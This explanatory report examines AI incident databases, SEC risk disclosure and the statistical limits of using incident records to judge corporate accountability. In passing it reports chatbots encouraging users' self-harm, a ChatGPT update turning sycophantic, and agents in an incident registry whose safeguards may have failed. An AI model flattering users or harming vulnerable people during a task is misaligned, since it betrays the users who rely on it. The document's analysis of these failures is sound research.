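To test this contrast, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, simulating what would happen if the type of harm made no difference. On average, companies would then have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also remained among the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds, so it is not simply due to different companies causing different harms.

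The choice of dates also made little difference. Databases list incidents a median of 117 days after the harm begins, so a company's next report may come out before the public has heard of the failure. But when the researchers used the databases' own dates throughout, 47% of incidents still had no matching disclosure.

Harms to society go undisclosed more often than system failures, but the difference is less clear-cut than the 98% figure suggests. That figure depends more on how the researchers classified the risks than the one for system failures does. When they replaced the 24 types of risk with seven broad categories, it fell to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then also counted as a warning about damage to the information environment. The figure for system failures stayed at 33%. Companies also sometimes mention society in vague terms. Alphabet, for example, warned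 in the same passage that covered the Gemini incident that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society".

### Should companies have to disclose harm to others?

The SEC's rules follow *financial materiality*, which requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Supporters of this standard expect serious harm to other people to cost investors money eventually, through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. *Impact materiality* would require companies to disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. *Double materiality* requires both kinds of disclosure.

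Allmendinger and colleagues argue that their results support double materiality, because financial materiality leaves out many harms that the public bears. They also cite a fall in injuries at US mines, after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, as evidence that publicity can change behaviour. The EU's reporting duties for AI incidents would not have the same effect, because companies must report to authorities but not to the public.

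SEC chairman Paul Atkins thinks this kind of information doesn't belong in investor filings. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing U.S. Capital Markets* (2025), he complained that interest groups, politicians and at times the SEC itself had "weaponized" disclosure to advance social and political agendas. He wants to limit mandatory disclosure to what is financially material, and cited a Supreme Court warning against burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

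Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed that companies define what they mean by AI and report how they use it and how their boards oversee it. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, SEC Chairman Atkins (2025) replied that investors already learn how AI affects companies under the existing rules. The committee still voted for a nonbinding recommendation, and Atkins later repeated his objection to "disclosure 'checklists'", as Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC chair outlines AI vision in first dedicated address* reports.

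The history of cybersecurity disclosure gives Atkins some support. Earlier research found that companies' warnings about cyber risks were associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure, and the association weakened. Requiring more AI warnings could easily have the same result.

His point about trivial information is less persuasive against a duty to report actual incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 86 incidents to Alphabet over about seven and a half years, or about one a month. A short list of them would hardly overwhelm readers of an annual report. But Alphabet presumably knows of many more failures than the AIID lists, and somebody would have to decide which to include.

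Atkins could also accept all of the study's figures and keep his view. If a harm to others costs the company nothing, then under financial materiality the company is right to leave it out. The figures would be a bigger problem for his view if the undisclosed incidents had cost companies large sums, but the researchers had no data on costs. Comparing the 950 incidents with later fines, lawsuits and changes in share prices would show whether companies are disclosing the incidents that are financially material.

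Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest a solution that would not require new SEC rules. If authorities fined companies for harming the public, those harms would become financial risks that companies would have to disclose to investors. The European Commission, for example, can already fine very large online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. But fines would lead to disclosure only where the harm breaks a law that the authorities are willing to enforce.

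The SEC's cybersecurity rules already require companies to file a current report about a material cyberattack. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a requirement for AI incidents modelled on this one. It would probably make disclosure faster and easier to find. But it would still apply only to material incidents, so Alphabet could probably have stayed silent about Gemini's message to the student.

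These changes to filings would not help with companies that do not file with the SEC. In 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents, the researchers could not identify a company that files with the SEC, sometimes because nobody had named an organisation. The private companies during the study period included OpenAI, TikTok, Anthropic and X. Strauss and colleagues propose bringing more of these companies into public reporting by reversing changes in the 2012 JOBS Act that let large private firms avoid it.

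## How much can incident records prove about accountability inside organisations?

Incident records can prove that a company responded to a failure, but they can hardly ever prove that it did not. On their own, they show almost nothing about whether anyone inside the company was responsible for the system. Most failures probably never reach a database, and those that do can make companies look more or less responsive than they are. The records also lack many relevant facts, and researchers misclassify some of the facts that are there.

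### Why silence proves so little

Someone who finds no response in a record may conclude that nobody responded, and then that nobody was responsible. Neither conclusion follows.

In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted by email that the airline's chatbot had misled Jake Moffatt. Outsiders could hardly have known about the email until a tribunal published its ruling on his claim a year later. If Moffatt had given up, the public would probably have no record of the airline's response.

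Even if an organisation never responded publicly to a failure, its silence doesn't show that nobody was responsible. Accountability inside an organisation depends on who has the duty and authority to prevent or repair a failure, and whom that person must answer to. A company can have these arrangements in place, repair the fault within a day and say nothing publicly on its lawyers' advice. A company can also issue a statement within hours when nobody there is responsible for the system.

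A company's silence after a failure is weak evidence that no one there clearly owns the AI system. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all failures involve systems with a clear owner. Companies make no public response to 90% of these failures, and none to 95% of failures involving systems without a clear owner. Silence after a failure then raises the probability that the system has no clear owner from 50% to 95/(90 + 95), or about 51%. Silence would be strong evidence only if companies nearly always responded publicly when the system had a clear owner.

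### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public database. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples.

| Filter | What must happen | A case that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | A job applicant never learns that software ranked them too low |
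| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | A family blames a caseworker for an algorithm's decision |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The operator deletes its logs |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A settlement requires the victim to stay silent |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a local Hungarian newspaper |
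| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A safeguard stopped the fault before it could do harm |

If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, the share that ends up in the database is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

Nobody has measured the real rates, and they surely differ from one filter to the next. But because the rates multiply, modest differences at each filter produce a very large difference overall. If 90% of another kind of failure passed each filter, the database would contain 53% of those failures, 34 times the share for the first kind.

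Mengesha and colleagues think a fatal self-driving car crash has a high chance of being included in an incident database, because it is dramatic, clearly involves AI and attracts a regulator. At the other extreme, they give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the system, and nobody ever formally identifies the pattern. The harm ends, but the public record contains neither the failure nor the repair.

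### How the filters bias response rates

A company's statement about a failure can help bring it into a database, because it gives reporters something to write about and may confirm that an AI system was involved. Suppose there are 1,000 failures and companies make public statements about 200 of them. If a database includes 10% of the failures with a statement and 2% of the others, it will contain 20 with a statement and 16 without. A researcher using the database would find a response rate of 56%, although the true rate is 20%.

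Quiet repairs have the opposite effect. Suppose companies quickly fix 400 of the 1,000 failures without announcing it, before most reporters hear of them. If the database captures 1% of these and 4% of the other 600, it will contain four fixed failures and 24 unfixed ones. The repair rate among recorded cases is 14%, although the true rate is 40%. The researcher may well report 0%, because nobody announced the four repairs.

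Both examples follow the same rule, which is easiest to write with odds (the number of cases with a response divided by the number without):

odds in the database = true odds × *k*

Here *k* is the probability that a failure with a response enters the database, divided by the probability that a failure without one does. It is 5 in the first example and ¼ in the second.

The same rule applies to the AIAAIC study, which found statements by the responsible party in 541 incidents and none in 519. The true rate among all failures would be about 17%, not 51%, if a statement made a failure five times as likely to enter the repository, and 84% if a statement made it only a fifth as likely. The 17% scenario seems more realistic for public statements, but nobody has estimated *k* for any of the databases.

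Publicity also changes how companies behave, because a company has little reason to comment publicly on a failure nobody has heard of. The response rates in the databases therefore mostly show how often companies respond under public pressure.

### Whose failures are missing

The AIID's sources are almost all in English, and large technology companies feature heavily in it. Richards and colleagues listed 16 such companies and found at least one of them behind 35% of all incidents, and behind 68% of those in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system. These companies have press offices that reporters know how to reach, so their response rate may be a poor guide to how a regional hospital or a small lender behaves.

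The same problem affects the comparison with securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the share of undisclosed risks may differ for companies that receive less coverage.

A few people have a large influence on what the AI Incident Database (AIID) contains. Most contributors have submitted only one report, while a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most prolific are current or former AIID editors. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. This is a sensible way to document a failure, but it can easily miss what the company did about it, since a repair months later may get only a short notice in the trade press.

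Articles about an incident can keep appearing for years, according to Mengesha and colleagues. An old record that mentions no repair may simply not have been updated. This is especially likely in the OECD monitor because of its four-day window.

Press attention also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, greater public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents to the AIID, but individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, but does not measure either.

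*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news coverage per fatal aviation accident increased between 1996 and 2017, even as fatal accidents became less frequent. A change in the rate of recorded responses to AI failures could likewise reflect changes in news coverage rather than in how companies respond.

### Counts without a denominator

The databases don't record how many times people used a system or how many failures a company knew about, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates or company response rates. A company with three recorded failures and no recorded response may have dealt properly with 300 others.

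Mengesha and colleagues show that counts can mislead without this information. They looked for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, an apparent sixfold increase.

They then estimated the number of such conversations from user surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI. By their estimate, US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%.

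The totals are rough and may well be too high, because they apply OpenAI's results from especially challenging conversations to every chatbot. The researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while the harm per conversation had fallen. Still, a sixfold rise in recorded incidents is compatible with chatbots becoming safer per conversation.

### Missing information

In the registry of AI agent incidents by Kumar and colleagues, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not establish whether the safeguards held, and none establish what level of access the agent had to its tools. The researchers treat these gaps as unknown, not as evidence that there was no safeguard. The other 97 records are unlikely to be typical, since people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

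Other researchers did not collect this information. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. They recorded the type of harm and the main failure, but not who developed or deployed the system or how the incident became public. They recommend separate duties for developers and deployers, but acknowledge that they base this on earlier writing about AI governance, not on their own counts. They want future versions to include the reporting channel. If most cases came from investigative journalism, they argue, that would itself be a problem, because society would be depending on a small number of specialised reporters.

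Some facts may be impossible to recover. Paeth and colleagues point out that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, because the developer and deployer may not know what happened either. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system.

One classification scheme applied to the AIID handles this uncertainty quite well by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeping the supporting text and the annotator's reasoning. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 188 of more than 750 incidents had these labels. Researchers could do the same for responses by separating "the company confirmed that it took no action" from "nobody found any information", since both usually appear as a blank at present.

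### Errors in classification

The language model that Xiao and colleagues used to classify the AIAAIC incidents agreed with human coders 87% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it identified rare actions accurately. The model found that someone had discontinued a product or feature in 47 of 1,060 incidents (4.4%). If that count is right, a program that always answered "no" would have been correct in 96% of incidents while missing every discontinuation.

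For each kind of action, the test behind the 87% used ten incidents chosen as positive examples and ten chosen as negative ones. In the full dataset, negative cases far outnumber positive ones, so even a low rate of false positives matters. If the model wrongly labelled 4.4% of the incidents without a discontinuation as having one, it would produce about 47 false discontinuations, enough to account for the whole count. With only ten negative examples, the test would have about a 64% chance (0.956¹⁰) of showing no false positives and missing the problem.

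For discontinuations, the model was wrong in three of the 20 test incidents. The researchers did not report how many of these errors were false alarms, but there is a clue in their scores for how well the model identified who had acted. They scored only incidents in which human coders had found the action, and gave each full, half or no marks. The average for discontinuations was 92.86%, which fits 6.5 marks out of seven incidents but is impossible with ten, so the number of incidents in which the human coders found a discontinuation was evidently not ten.

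The most natural explanation is that the ten positive examples were incidents the model had flagged, and that the human coders rejected three of them. If so, about 33 of the 47 discontinuations were real, though with a sample of ten the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 44. The model may also have missed some. If it missed a discontinuation in 3% of the 1,013 incidents it did not flag, that would add about 30 cases. The false positives and missed cases could roughly cancel out, but the test is too small to tell.

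Human coders disagree, especially about responsibility. Jiao and colleagues had two people independently classify 150 incidents and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the main failure, both below the usual 0.80 threshold for firm conclusions. One of the hardest distinctions was between using a system in an inappropriate setting (398 incidents) and failing to comply with rules or governance requirements (227 incidents). This distinction matters for accountability because only the second category implies that someone broke an existing rule.

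### What the records can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of response exists, but not to show how common it is. Within about a week, for instance, OpenAI published the likely causes of the sycophancy in a ChatGPT update and a plan to prevent a repeat.

The records can also set a minimum for the amount of harm, as long as researchers check them first. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles that described no single event, they had only three individual cases left. Many records also contain only allegations, which cannot count towards a minimum if they turn out to be false.

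Comparisons of similar cases are more useful for studying accountability. Richards and colleagues relied on them because the AIID is not representative. One example is the schools that dealt with deepfakes of their pupils. Administrators in Beverly Hills promptly informed parents across the district, which shows that a school could do this without waiting for a new law. This case doesn't show whether most schools could have done the same, or whether most did.

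There is also a mathematical reason to trust comparisons between sectors more than overall rates. Suppose hospitals respond publicly to 20% of their AI failures and banks to 40%, and a response makes a failure five times as likely to enter the database in both sectors. The recorded response rates will be 56% and 77%, both much too high. But the recorded odds of a response will still be 2.7 times as high for banks as for hospitals, which is the true ratio, because the fivefold increase applies to both sectors and cancels out.

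Mengesha and colleagues make a similar argument for comparing two periods, since a constant bias affects both equally. The argument fails if *k* differs between the groups. For example, a statement from Google is news almost anywhere, while one from a local bank may attract no attention. Comparisons therefore work best between organisations of similar size and prominence in the same country, over the same period.

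### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can also calculate the lowest and highest rates that the evidence allows, an approach called partial identification and associated with the economist Charles Manski. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends it for databases like the AIID, which over-represent highly visible events.

Suppose a researcher examines 100 recorded incidents. The company responded in 40 of them, court documents establish that it did not respond in another 20, and there is no information about its response in the remaining 40. Without further assumptions, the researcher can say only that the response rate is between 40%, if no company responded in those remaining cases, and 80%, if every company did.

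The range is far wider if we ask about all failures, not just recorded ones. Suppose the 100 incidents are a tenth of the 1,000 that happened. The lowest possible rate is then 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The highest is 98%, because companies might have responded to all 900 unrecorded failures as well as the 40 recorded ones where the response is unknown. If the database held only 1.6% of failures, as in the six filters example, the range would be at least 98 percentage points wide whatever the records contained.

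The range narrows if we assume that companies issued public statements about unrecorded failures no more often than about recorded ones. This is plausible because a statement tends to attract coverage. The assumption lowers the upper limit from 98% to 80% but leaves the lower limit at 4%. It is much less plausible for repairs, because a company may be just as willing to fix a fault that the public never hears about.

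Bounds are more informative when most of the answers are known. In the agent registry, real harm occurred in 33% of the records in which an agent itself took the action. In 113 records, some of them outside that group, it was debatable who or what had acted. Kumar and colleagues reassigned these records to make the share as low as possible and then as high as possible, which gave a range of 27% to 42%. The same kind of range for how often safeguards failed across the whole registry would be at least 80 percentage points wide, because the answer is missing for 390 of the 487 records.

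### Better ways to study accountability

Researchers could randomly select recorded incidents and ask the companies involved when staff learned of the failure, who had the authority to stop the system, and what changed afterwards. They should also ask for supporting documents, such as a change log, because a company could easily make its account look better in hindsight. If 200 companies were selected and all answered, the margin of error would be at most about seven percentage points.

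Getting answers would be the hard part. If 120 of the 200 replied and 96 of those had fixed the fault, the true share for the sample could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Companies that had fixed the fault would also be more likely to reply. Promising confidentiality might help, and so would sending the questions through a regulator that can require an answer.

This approach would still miss every failure that never reached a database. Srivastava and Sah suggest working with the organisations that use AI systems and analysing their audit data. That data could include near misses, which news reports rarely cover, and the number of decisions a system made, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. But only some organisations would agree to take part, and they would probably be the better-run ones.

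If two databases collect incidents independently, their overlap can be used to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one holds 300 incidents, the other holds 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 20% of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 200/0.2, or 1,000. Together the databases hold 440 distinct incidents, so both have missed 560.

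*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to deaths at sea. The study notes which of several reporting systems recorded each incident, divides the incidents into groups, and uses the recording patterns to estimate how many in each group no system recorded. AI failures could be grouped by language or type of harm.

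But AI incident databases are not independent, because they rely on many of the same news stories. In the example above, if there were 2,000 real incidents, independent databases should have only 30 in common. If shared sources doubled that to 60, the method would still give an estimate of 1,000, half the true number.

Differences in scope cause the opposite error. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 entries in AIAAIC and 657 in the AIID on May 5, 2024, and found that the two had slightly different scopes and different data structures. AIAAIC accepts controversies that the AIID would reject, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high. Researchers would have to remove the entries that only one database could accept before estimating the total.

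Kumar and colleagues, who merged 115 duplicates while building their registry, are more sceptical. They argue that duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events were never disclosed, because the sources overlap and were not a random sample. That objection is right about harms that no victim could detect, since these cannot appear in any database. For failures that could have made the news, an estimate based on overlap would still be useful, probably as a minimum.

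Researchers could also use the overlap between the AIID and AIAAIC to estimate how many responses the records miss. For incidents in both databases, they could check how often one database's articles mention a company statement or repair that the other's do not. This would take fairly little work, because Allmendinger and colleagues have already grouped records of the same event.

Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to securities filings, and researchers could do the same with court records, recall notices and regulators' decisions. These documents often contain details that news reports lack, such as internal messages, the date of a repair or the name of the person who approved a system.

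Starting from the official files would be even better. Researchers could take every recall of automated driving software in a given year and look for the same failures in the AIID. The share they found would show how well the database captures such cases, and they could use the recall notices to identify repairs missing from its records.

Official files are also incomplete. Many disputes settle before any internal documents become public, and regulators investigate only some failures. Even in aviation, only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report, according to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*. A regulator with the power to demand internal documents could avoid much of this problem by requesting them for a random sample of failures, including ones that never led to a lawsuit or a scandal.
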